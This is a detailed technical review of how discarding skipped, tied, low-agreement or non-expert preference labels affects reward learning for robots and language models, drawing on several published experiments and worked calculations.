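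Suppose a driving instructor prefers a car that waits for a larger gap in traffic, and three untrained labellers prefer one that pulls out sooner. On the extension view, the designer's own preference determines which labels are correct. If the designer would have waited, the three labels are errors and discarding them does no harm. But the instructor is wrong if the designer would have pulled out. The instructor's expertise matters only if the designer wants the car to drive as instructors recommend.

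On the evidence view, whose label to trust depends on the question. Suppose the question is factual, such as which car is less likely to crash, and the instructor is right 95% of the time and each of three non-experts 75%, with independent errors. When all three contradict the instructor, they have a 59% chance of being right. If only two non-experts had answered and both contradicted the instructor, the instructor would be right 68% of the time. Discarding every non-expert label would therefore waste information, even though each one is less reliable. But if all three misjudged the gap because of the same camera angle, their agreement would add little, and the instructor's label would be the better guide.

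If the question is which ride passengers would prefer, the instructor is just one passenger. The three-to-one split is then the evidence, and a unanimous label would misrepresent it. Coyne argues that designers who want to learn a population's preferences should avoid using agreement between labellers, or agreement with the designers' own answers, as a test of quality, because disagreement may accurately describe the population.

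The authority view also gives the instructor no extra vote, but here the reason is that the labellers' decision binds the designer, even if the designer thinks it mistaken. The decision is binding only if the group is representative and the designer has agreed to accept its decisions. An ordinary crowd of paid workers doesn't qualify, especially after a filter has removed those who disagreed with the researchers. Coyne considers it inconsistent to claim the public's authority for labels while selecting or correcting labellers to match the designer. A group's decision can be both evidence and binding, as a jury's verdict is.

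Vague instructions can leave labellers to decide whose view to apply. A labeller told to make sure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may apply company policy, their own judgement or what they think the community believes. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why agreement is often low. Some experts and non-experts could therefore disagree because they are answering different questions, and clearer instructions might remove those disagreements even if the labellers' expertise stayed the same.

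Coyne's main recommendation is to split the judgement into separate dimensions and decide what the labellers are there to do for each one. For the two cars, a researcher could ask instructors which manoeuvre was safer and passengers which was more comfortable. A discarded answer about safety would then probably be a mistake, while one about comfort would be a passenger's preference. If the researcher asks only which car drove better, they can't tell from the label whether a discarded answer was a mistake or a preference.

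## What does the learner lose when skipped and tied comparisons are discarded?

A tie is evidence that two clips have similar rewards, but a skip is harder to interpret. The labeller may have found the clips about equally good, or may have been unable to follow them.

Labellers sometimes skip a pair even though they understand both clips perfectly. If one car is faster and the other safer, a labeller may be unable to rank them. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, call such pairs "incomparable" and object to the common practice of discarding them as though the labeller had been irrational. Incomparable clips are different from tied ones. If two clips were exactly tied, making one car slightly faster should be enough for the labeller to prefer it, but a labeller who can't weigh speed against safety would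 still be unable to choose.

Drago and colleagues give each clip a separate reward for each objective and allow four answers. The probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to a score. For "A is better", the score is half the sum of A's leads over B across all objectives, and for "B is better" it is the negative of that. A tie has a constant score. The score for "incomparable" grows with the spread of the leads, so it is high when A is far ahead on one objective and far behind on another. The table applies this model to two pairs of clips, with the tie score set to 1.

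| A's leads on speed and safety | A is better | B is better | Tie | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 47.5% | 17.5% |
| 3 and −3 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 3.7% | 93.7% |

The leads add up to zero in both pairs, so a learner with a single reward can't tell the pairs apart. Discarding the ties and skips would not bias that learner, because in this model the ratio of "A" answers to "B" answers always equals e raised to the sum of the leads. A Bradley-Terry learner therefore still recovers the total reward from the remaining labels. But it loses the evidence of where the objectives conflict, which a designer would need to decide later how much speed to give up for safety.

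Recovering the separate objectives is hard even when the skips are kept. Training can settle on a poor solution, and with three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of rewards fit the labels equally well. The model also assumes that every skip reflects a conflict between objectives, so it would treat skips caused by unreadable videos as hard trade-offs.

### Which comparisons go missing

Discarding labels at random only shrinks the data. If a researcher loses a random 100 of 1,000 labels, the remaining 900 cover roughly the same mix of comparisons, and the margins of error grow by about 5%.

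Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022), in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, give some idea of how losing these labels affects an agent's performance. They trained simulated robots with different numbers of errorless scripted labels. The table shows normalised returns for PEBBLE, a widely used training method. A normalised return is the agent's score divided by the score of an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over the training run.

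| Task | Smaller number of labels | Larger number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 0.34 (100 labels) | 0.74 (500 labels) |
| Four-legged walking | 0.38 (100) | 0.56 (500) |
| Running | 0.40 (100) | 0.86 (500) |
| Pressing a button | 0.48 (5,000) | 0.66 (10,000) |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 0.17 (5,000) | 0.28 (10,000) |

Losing half or four-fifths of the labels lowers the return a lot. But if the return rises by the same amount with every doubling of the labels, losing a random 10% would lower it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The return had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.26 across repeated runs with the larger numbers of labels, so an experiment with ten runs would be unlikely to detect such a loss.

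Discarding comparisons does a different kind of damage when it depends on the behaviour in the clips. Suppose labellers skip every pair in which both robots have fallen over. The remaining labels may all be correct, but none shows whether starting to get up is better than lying still. The reward model has to extrapolate from labels on upright robots, and the agent trains on those extrapolated rewards whenever it falls. Dropping every pair that most people could not judge leaves the same kind of gap.

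Discarding skipped comparisons does more harm when skipping depends on which answer the labeller would have given. Suppose 60 people in 100 prefer clip A and 40 prefer clip B, but B's advantage is hard to see and half of its supporters skip. The remaining labels favour A by 60 to 20, so the odds are 3 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1. Collecting more labels in the same way would make the learner's estimate more precise without correcting this error.

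### How much is a label on a close pair worth?

People are most likely to tie or skip close pairs, but under the Bradley-Terry model, these are the pairs for which a label that names a winner gives the most information about the reward gap. Let p be the probability that a labeller prefers A to B, and set the reliability parameter to 1. When the reward gap changes slightly, the log-probability of the label changes at a rate of 1 − p if the labeller chose A and −p if they chose B. The variance of that rate is the Fisher information, p(1 − p), which is largest when p = 1/2. With n labels on a pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(n·p(1 − p)).

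| Reward gap | Chance of preferring the better clip | Information per label | Standard error with 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.47 |

Each choice gives less information about the gap when the gap is large, because widening it further changes people's choices less. When the gap grows from 0 to 1, A's expected share of 100 choices rises from 50 to 73. When it grows from 3 to 4, the share rises only from 95 to 98. Discarding 100 choices between equally good clips therefore loses as much information about the size of the gap as discarding about 550 choices at a gap of 3.

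The calculation applies when the learner already has a rough estimate of the gap, so it doesn't show that close pairs are the best ones to label. If the learner can't yet predict which clip is better, a label on a clear pair provides far more information. Suppose the learner assigns equal probability to A being ahead by 3 and behind by 3. One label then provides 0.72 of the 1 bit needed to settle which clip is better. If the gap is 0.2 instead of 3, one label provides 0.007 bits, about a hundredth as much.

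An even split can also be uninformative. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that two copies of the same clip are an ideal question under a popular rule for choosing pairs. The learner can't predict which copy the person will choose, but it already knows that the gap between them is zero, so the answer is useless. The paper recommends pairs for which the learner is unsure of the answer but the person is not.

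The figure of 0.25 also doesn't apply to someone who can't follow the clips. Their clicks would split evenly whatever the gap was, and so carry no information about it. Forcing a choice therefore yields a useful label from someone who finds two clips close, but only noise from someone who is confused.

### Two models of ties

The effect of discarding ties depends on how people decide that two clips are tied. It differs between two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model, by Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970). *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) uses both for language models, and *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010) uses both for ranking. If a is e raised to the reward of clip A, and b is the same quantity for clip B, then the odds of preferring A under the ordinary Bradley-Terry model are a/b.

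Davidson's model adds a third term to the denominator:

$$P(A) = \frac{a}{a + b + \nu\sqrt{ab}}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{b}{a + b + \nu\sqrt{ab}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{ab}}{a + b + \nu\sqrt{ab}}$$

The number ν describes how readily the labeller calls ties. P(A) and P(B) have the same denominator, so it cancels when the learner drops the ties:

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(A) + P(B)} = \frac{a}{a + b}$$

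This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so the remaining labels show the correct odds.

In Rao and Kupper's model, a labeller calls a tie unless the difference they perceive exceeds a threshold:

$$P(A) = \frac{a}{a + \theta b}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{b}{\theta a + b}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(A) - P(B)$$

The threshold θ is at least 1, and at 1 there are no ties. The denominators now differ, so they don't cancel:

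$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{a}{b} \times \frac{\theta a + b}{a + \theta b}$$

When A is better and θ is above 1, the second factor is also above 1, so dropping ties exaggerates A's lead. With true odds of 2 and a threshold of 2, A wins with probability 2/(2 + 2) = 50%, B wins with probability 1/(4 + 1) = 20%, and the other 30% are ties. Dropping the ties raises the odds from 2 to 2.5. The table compares this with a Davidson labeller who also calls 30% of comparisons ties. Its last column shows what a learner infers if it keeps ties and stores them as (0.5, 0.5), counting each tie as half a win for each clip.

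| Labeller | A wins | Tie | B wins | Odds with ties dropped | Odds with ties as half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must choose (Bradley-Terry) | 66.7% | — | 33.3% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Davidson | 46.7% | 30% | 23.3% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Rao and Kupper | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.5 | 1.9 |

In Davidson's model, ties replace 30% of each side's forced-choice wins. In Rao and Kupper's, they replace 25% of A's wins and 40% of B's, because someone who mistakenly sees B ahead usually sees only a small lead, which falls below the threshold for choosing a winner. Discarding ties therefore preserves the ratio of A's wins to B's under Davidson's model but inflates it under Rao and Kupper's. Counting each tie as half a win for each side makes the gap look too small under both models, so neither of these usual methods is always right.

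The exaggeration never changes which clip is ahead. With a threshold of 2, it stretches small gaps by a third and adds at most 0.69 to large ones. Because this stretch is fairly even, it makes little difference to an agent, whose behaviour depends on the relative sizes of rewards. It matters more when labellers have different thresholds. If experts had a threshold of 4 and non-experts never called ties, the odds in the remaining labels on this pair would be 3 for experts and 2 for non-experts, even though both groups had the same reward function.

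*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that if people really perceive ties, withholding the tie button also distorts the size of the learned reward gaps, because it forces them to choose. For example, if they split their would-be ties evenly, the effect is the same as recording each tie as half a win for each side. An experiment could show which model fits people better by having them label the same pairs with and without a tie button and checking whether the button reduces each side's wins by the same proportion.

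Dropping ties wastes information even when it causes no bias. Ties become rarer as the gap grows, so their frequency is evidence of its size. The table shows the share of the information about the gap that a learner loses by dropping ties, for the same two labellers as before, assuming the learner knows how readily each labeller declares a tie.

| Reward gap | Davidson | Rao and Kupper |
|---|---|---|
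| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.69 (odds of 2) | 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 42% | 67% |

A tie favours neither clip, so it can't help the learner decide which of two nearly equal clips is slightly better. When one clip is clearly better, most labels favour it whether the gap is 3 or 4, so the number of ties is a better guide to the gap's size. A learner that drops ties may therefore lose more information on clear pairs than on close ones, though any comparison of a clear pair contains little information.

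### Using ties and ignoring them

Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated users who could answer "About Equal". Each user had a random reward function, a weighted sum of features such as a car's speed and its distance from the centre of the lane. After every answer, the learner updated its estimate of the weights. One version learned from "About Equal" answers with a formula of the Rao and Kupper type, while the other ignored those answers and removed the pair so that it would not ask again. The researchers measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones.

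Using the ties improved learning in three of the four tasks: driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching among obstacles with a robot arm. The effect was very small in the fourth, an abstract control problem. The pattern was the same for both methods of choosing pairs. The researchers present the results as curves and don't state the size of the gains.

These were favourable conditions for ties. The simulated users were never confused and followed the learner's own formula. At their threshold, two equally good clips would produce a tie 46% of the time. Bıyık and colleagues also ran a study with real people, but didn't give them an "About Equal" option. In another simulation, where users' thresholds varied and the learner didn't know them, offering the option still helped, but less than when the learner knew the threshold.

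*RENEW* (2026) found no consistent benefit from including ties. It trains programs to predict what will happen next in three puzzle environments, using 10,000 labels from a script that picks the more accurate of two predictions. A tie is a pair with exactly equal errors. The paper compares leaving ties out with storing them as 0.5, for both a new training method and a simpler one. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, including ties reduced the simpler method's error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised the new method's from 0.078 to 0.085. Most differences were within the margins of error.

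The two experiments are compatible. Bıyık's learner had a proper formula for ties, whereas storing a tie as 0.5 is the workaround that shrinks gaps. The tasks also differ, so the formula may not fully explain the different results.

When Lee and colleagues chose pairs on which the reward model was uncertain, their scripted teacher called more ties, but their four-legged robot learned to walk better than with other ways of choosing pairs. They suggest that uncertain pairs are more informative. They didn't retrain without the ties, so the benefit may have come entirely from the other labels.

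### Is a missing label better than a wrong one?

The same benchmark includes a teacher that skips some pairs and a teacher that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Lee and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, ten times for each combination. Both algorithms did fairly well with the skipping teacher and with an errorless one, but often did badly with the erring teacher. On four-legged walking, which the paper gives as an example of a hard task, agents did even better with the skipping teacher than with one that labeled every pair correctly. They also did better with a teacher that called near-equal pairs ties. The paper shows the returns only in charts and gives no figures for the skipping or erring teacher in the text.

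It is not entirely clear which pairs the skipping teacher discards, because Lee and colleagues describe two different rules. In their printed algorithm, the teacher skips a pair when both clips earn less than a tenth of the agent's current average for a clip of that length. If an average clip earns 30, the teacher skips a pair with totals of 2 and 1 but picks a winner when the totals are 25 and 26. In their discussion of the results, however, they describe the teacher as skipping pairs "with similar behaviors".

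Later papers have repeated the rule in different forms. *RIME* (2024) follows the printed algorithm. Kim and Choi's *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) does too, except that its threshold depends on a fixed collection of clips. It also combines skipping with four other imperfections, so its experiments can't isolate the effect of skipping. The 2022 paper by Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald and its longer version, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), instead describe a teacher that discards a random 10% of pairs. They used Lee's published code, so the description may be wrong, perhaps because the threshold setting is 0.1.

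A random 10% loss should do little harm, as the earlier figures suggest, but skipping poor pairs leaves a gap in the data. The good results suggest that the gap didn't matter much on these tasks. It may even have helped, because an errorless teacher picks a winner between two fallen robots when one moves only slightly more usefully, and the loss treats that label the same as one that separates a fall from a good stride. The good results could also be due to chance. In the 2022 experiments, returns on four-legged walking had a standard deviation of 0.21 with 500 labels, so two groups of ten runs would have to differ by about 0.18 for the difference to be convincing.

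The comparison between the teachers is also uneven, because one errs on 10% of all pairs while the other skips an unstated share of poor ones. The Bradley-Terry model allows a fairer comparison. A learner loses some information when a random 10% of its labels are flipped, even if it knows the error rate. The table shows how many correct labels it could lose at random instead and lose the same amount of information.

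| Reward gap | Information per label, none flipped | Information per label, 10% flipped | Equivalent random loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 36% of labels |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.115 | 42% |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.011 | 76% |

By this measure, one wrong label does as much damage as about four to eight missing ones. If the learner doesn't account for the errors, they also bias its estimates, so that it estimates a gap of 3 as 1.8. Errors that follow a pattern could do more harm than these random ones.

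A missing label therefore usually does less harm than a wrong one, unless discarding removes a very large share of the labels or a whole kind of behaviour. This supports letting confused labellers skip. If people can't follow 10% of the pairs, and those pairs are otherwise typical, skipping them loses 10% of the information. If people guess instead, half their guesses are wrong, and the loss ranges from 19% for equally good clips to 56% at a gap of 3. A separate "about equal" button would keep people from skipping close pairs they understand.

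## Does training only on labels that people agree on help?

Researchers sometimes discard pairs because labellers disagreed about them, even if no labeller skipped them. In the closest test on a simulated robot, training on the pairs with the most agreement did no better overall than training on a random selection, while training on the pairs with the least agreement did clearly worse.

Metcalf and colleagues tested this in the study where 50 people labelled each pair of clips. They mainly wanted to know whether scripted teachers are a fair substitute for people. The tasks were to make a simulated two-legged walker stand, walk and run. For each task, they trained one agent on the crowd's labels, one on a script's labels and one on the true reward, and repeated the training with ten random seeds.

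Every agent spent its first 10,000 steps exploring without a task. People then labeled pairs of clips at step 10,000 and every 20,000 steps after that until step 190,000. The agent then trained on the final reward model until step 500,000. In each round, people judged 200 pairs and could prefer either clip, call them equal or answer "cannot tell". The researchers used the majority answer as the label, but dropped pairs where that answer was "cannot tell" (27 pairs in the first round). They trained the reward model on 100 of the remaining pairs.

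### The crowd and the script

The first round used the same 200 pairs for all three tasks, so it allows a direct comparison. The table shows how often the crowd's majority label matched the script's, and the normalised returns of agents trained for 20,000 steps on either set of labels.

| Task | Labels that matched | Return with crowd labels | Return with scripted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
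| Walking | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Running | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

The crowd's labels did better on every task, although they often differed from the script's. Many of the differences were probably ties. The crowd called some pairs equal, whereas the script always picked a winner, even between two robots that were both flailing. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that these ties gave the crowd its advantage, but they didn't retrain without them to check. (The returns near 1 for running don't mean that the robot ran well. So early in training, the agent with the true reward had probably barely learned to run either.)

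Over the full training, the script came out ahead:

| Task | Labels | Return up to step 190,000 | Return from then to step 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| | Script | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Walking | Crowd | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| | Script | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Running | Crowd | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| | Script | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Agents trained on crowd labels and on scripted labels did about equally well while new labels were arriving, so the crowd's early lead appears only in the first-round test. After the last round, the agents trained on scripted labels began to outperform the others.

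Meanwhile, agreement among people increased, with Fleiss' kappa rising from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Agreement was therefore high just before the crowd's agents fell behind. This was clearest for standing, where people agreed strongly on most pairs by the eighth round, unlike for walking or running. Yet over all of training, the crowd matched the script least often on standing, and its standing agents ended up furthest behind. People who agree may share a standard that differs from the reward function used to score the agent. For example, the crowd's "walking" agent learned to run, with both feet leaving the ground.

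Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people are worse than a script at guiding an agent whose behaviour is already close to the target. However, the gap opened when the labels stopped, and the agent then trained for 310,000 steps on a reward model that nobody corrected. If the crowd's reward model contained more errors than the script's, the agent's exploiting them over those steps could also explain the gap. Collecting labels until the end of training would show which explanation is right.

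### Choosing pairs by agreement

For the selection test, Metcalf and colleagues ranked the first-round pairs by how much the 50 people agreed. They trained agents on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least, or a random 100:

| Task | Most agreement | Random | Least agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Walking | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Running | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.87 |

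Agents trained on the random pairs did better at standing and much better at walking. Agents trained on the most-agreed pairs had a slightly higher return at running, but the difference was within one standard deviation.

Selecting for agreement also removed the crowd's advantage over the script in standing and walking, where scripted labels had produced returns of 0.54 and 0.69. This may be because the selection removed ties. Metcalf and colleagues scored each pair with this index:

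$$\text{agreement} = \alpha\left(\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\lVert u\rVert} - 1\right)$$

Here x lists the share of votes for each answer, u is an even split between the answers, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The paper describes u as (0.5, 0.5), a tie. If a vote for "equal" counted as half a vote for each clip, a pair that all 50 people called equal would score 0 and land in the least-agreed set. The most-agreed set would then contain hardly any ties. But one of the paper's charts seems to count the four possible answers separately, which would give the same pair the highest possible score.

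The paper's misprint of the scaling constant α doesn't affect the selection test, because multiplying every score by the same constant doesn't change the ranking.

The test has more serious limits. Only about 30 pairs reached even moderate agreement, so most of the "most agreed" pairs were still contentious. Dropping the "cannot tell" pairs left only 173, so the 100 most agreed and 100 least agreed pairs shared 27 pairs, which probably made the two sets' results more alike. The test also covered a single round at the start of training, when the robot was mostly flailing, and filtering might work differently on later clips. The 2,033 labellers were anonymous, so it is unknown whether any were experts or whether experts would have agreed on different pairs.

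All three sets in the test had 100 pairs, which favored filtering because a project that discards contentious pairs normally ends up with less data. Such a project also has to pay for several labels per pair to measure agreement. Metcalf and colleagues collected about 280,000 labels to train on at most 1,000 pairs per task.

### Why agreement favours easy pairs

If labellers share the same standard, agreement mostly measures how much the clips differ in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, two labellers agree on 50% of pairs with no reward gap, 61% with a gap of 1 and 91% with a gap of 3. Keeping only high-agreement pairs therefore selects for large reward gaps.

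Pairs that people agree on can all reflect the same distinction. Suppose five clips show a fallen robot and five show an upright one. They form 45 pairs, 25 of which put a fallen robot beside an upright one. A researcher who keeps the 25 pairs with the most agreement will probably keep these. A reward model could predict all 25 labels by giving 1 point for being upright and 0 for having fallen. It would learn nothing about which upright robot walks better or which fallen one is starting to get up.

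The other 20 pairs have the opposite problem, because none of them shows that being upright is better than lying on the floor. A random selection includes both kinds of pair, which may be why it did best on two of the three tasks.

The majority can also be right when agreement is low. Suppose 40 of 50 labellers can't see any difference and click at random, while the other 10 notice that A is better. Two labellers would agree only 52% of the time, giving a kappa of 0.04. But the majority would still choose A about 92% of the time, because the random clicks mostly cancel out. This could explain how the first-round labels, with a kappa of only about 0.1, trained useful agents. With only one label per pair, as in most projects, the label would be right just 60% of the time, and a researcher who could identify such labels would have a stronger case for discarding them.

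### The same test on summaries

Gooding and Mansoor ran a similar test on the Reddit summaries from the 2020 project. They drew four sets of 2,000 comparisons: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a mixture that reflected the range of agreement in the full dataset, and a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 new comparisons. The mixed set produced the most accurate model and the low-agreement set clearly the least accurate.

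They also checked how well each model's scores matched experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 would mean the model and the experts ranked the summaries identically.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
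| Mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor argue that models learn superficial lessons from high-agreement comparisons, because people agree most when one summary is obviously worse. The mixed set did best on coherence and relevance, which are hard to judge and on which experts and non-experts often disagree. But the mixed and random sets had similar ranges of agreement, and their correlations for factual consistency were 0.35 and 0.69, respectively. If two similar sets can differ that much, some of the other differences are probably due to chance too. The low-agreement set's poor result is more convincing, since it came last on all four qualities.

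When Gooding and Mansoor used the reward models to train a small language model, the mixed set again did best and the low-agreement set worst. The high-agreement model brought no improvement on two of the three measures. All three measures count words shared with a reference summary, which is a crude test of quality. Gooding and Mansoor suggest letting software generate and label easy comparisons so that people can focus on the hard ones.

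### Unanimous labels and the cost of losing data

Requiring unanimity can remove most of a dataset. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people rate the toxicity of 1,761 chatbot answers on a five-point scale, with about three raters per answer. They then trained seven language models with direct preference optimisation, which uses preferences without a separate reward model. An AI judge scored the toxicity of the models' outputs from 0 to 1.

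| Ratings used for training | Approximate amount of data | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 ratings | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 1,761 answers | 0.229 |
| The most common rating for each answer | 1,761 answers | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | 1,761 answers | 0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | 260 answers | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The weak result for unanimous ratings is poor evidence for this, because raters differed on about 85% of the answers and keeping only the unanimous ratings left very little data. The comparison between the average and the most common rating is better evidence, because both use one rating per answer. But three raters choosing among five grades will often pick three different ones, and the researchers then chose one of the three at random. That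 may be why the most common rating did hardly better than a single rater's. Lower toxicity is also not quite the same as giving raters what they prefer.

### Filters that don't measure agreement between people

Few public datasets have several labels per pair, so researchers often filter by something other than agreement. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) groups the existing methods by whether they rely on an AI judge, a reward model's scores or simple rules. These filters have had mixed results.

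One option is to filter labels by the labellers' own confidence. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) removed the least confident labels from MultiPref and trained a language model on the rest. The model's win rate against a version of GPT-4 fell from 39.5% to 38.7%, but its win rate corrected for answer length rose from 35.6% to 36.1%. On a second, more demanding test, its win rate rose from 43.7% to 45.2%. These changes are small, and the paper reports no significance test for them.

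Filtering helped more in *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025). A reward model trained only on the "robust" pairs in a public dataset from Anthropic produced better policies than one trained on the full dataset. The paper takes this as a sign that the dataset contains noisy pairs. It doesn't measure robustness by the share of people who agreed, so the result doesn't contradict the tests on walking robots and summaries.

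How much filtering helps seems to depend on the quality of the data. *WorldPM* (2025) used existing reward models to filter preference data from Quora and Stack Exchange. Filtering raised the score on a standard test of reward models from 69.0 to 85.4 for the Quora data, but only from 84.4 to 84.9 for the Stack Exchange data. This kind of filtering also passes on some of what the existing reward models learned, so the gain may not come only from removing bad labels.

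A very strict filter can make a model worse. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), discarding the 90% of pairs with the smallest score differences made performance "plummet" on two benchmarks. The paper infers that some harder pairs are worth keeping, but a model trained on a tenth of the data might do badly whichever pairs were kept.

If a label is wrong, correcting it preserves more data than discarding it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two reward models to decide which labels to keep and which to reverse. People who checked these decisions agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversals. Reversing a label makes sense only if one answer is really better, so it doesn't help when people disagree because their tastes differ. Kraus and Kroll apply the same distinction to discarding labels, and recommend removing disagreement when a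 question has one right answer and keeping it when the answer depends on people's experiences and beliefs.

### Answers that express no preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often answer without having a preference, so some labels may reflect neither a mistake nor a difference in taste. They draw on public opinion research, in which Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question again months later. Political scientists call such answers "non-attitudes".

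Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar cases in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which one person had rated an identical exchange twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. In one exchange, the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. The same person rated it 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers sorted the 44 cases by their likely cause:

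| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | 25 | The greeting rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| A preference made up on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | An answer that only repeated the question, rated 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

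They recommend discarding answers that express no preference, or giving them less weight, but improving the question when people make up a preference on the spot. For instance, raters could see the neutral answer about Kanye West as balanced or evasive, so asking about each of those qualities separately might produce steadier ratings.

The table includes only inconsistent ratings, so it can't show how common each cause is among all labels. In a wider set of 683 repeated or nearly repeated ratings, about 80% differed by less than 15 points. The causes are also the researchers' interpretations. Someone who rates a greeting 10 and later 100 may have used the scale differently each time, which would matter less if they were choosing between two clips.

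Ghafouri and colleagues then examined the effect of removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. The paper reports that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

The paper's appendix suggests a smaller effect. It describes a simulation that sampled five raters per request and counted the request as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with sampling from all raters, sampling from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests in PluriHarms, or about 11%, and sampling from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure seems to add the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

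The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a topic with how much they vary across random sets of requests. If five requests about cruelty to animals range from mild teasing to graphic torture, someone who rates all five at 90 looks consistent, while someone who rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 in order of severity may look inconsistent. The filter could remove people who make finer distinctions and keep those who consider everything on the topic harmful, which could account for some of the 13-point difference.

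Changing the verdicts doesn't necessarily improve them. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model, and they leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would produce a better one.

They suggest showing each labeller 5% to 8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. Unlike a filter based on agreement with other people, this doesn't penalise someone for holding an unusual view consistently. But even a labeller with clear preferences will contradict themselves about half the time if two clips are equally good. The repeated items should therefore include some clear pairs, on which an attentive labeller with a real preference would rarely change their answer.

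## Do agents trained on non-experts' labels perform worse?

Non-experts' labels apparently trained an agent as well as experts' labels did in the closest thing to a direct test, by Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*. They used GEAR, a system that lets a robot practise without anyone returning it to the start. GEAR uses labels only to decide where to explore, so the result is weak evidence about most other agents.

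The agent was a point on a floor plan of four rooms with narrow doors. It had to travel between the two rooms furthest apart within 50 steps. Labellers saw two positions and a goal, and said which position was closer or that they couldn't judge. Balsells and colleagues collected labels from four sources:

| Source | People | Labels | Labels per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid crowd workers | 66 | 445 | 7 |
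| A crowd of mostly computer scientists and roboticists | 29 | 752 | 26 |
| One non-expert, an acquaintance of the researchers | 1 | 327 | 327 |
| One expert, who knew the project and its algorithm | 1 | 341 | 341 |

The paid crowd originally had 78 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each received 50 cents to answer 12 questions. Eight were about the four rooms, and four were control questions about another task, with known answers. Workers had to answer every question, with at most one wrong answer and one "I don't know" on the control questions. The researchers discarded all labels from the 12 workers who didn't meet these requirements.

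This filter was fairly loose, since someone who clicked left or right at random would pass the control questions 31% of the time. It still removed 15% of the workers, probably including many of the least careful. The remaining 66 should have answered 528 questions about the four rooms but supplied only 445 labels. The other 83 answers, or 16%, were probably "I don't know". The agent therefore never trained on answers from people who failed the control questions, or on pairs that a worker couldn't judge.

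Balsells and colleagues plot a learning curve for each of the four sources of labels and conclude that non-experts' labels did not degrade performance. They do not give the success rates in the text. Each source also seems to have supplied labels for only one training run, so chance could have hidden a moderate difference or created one.

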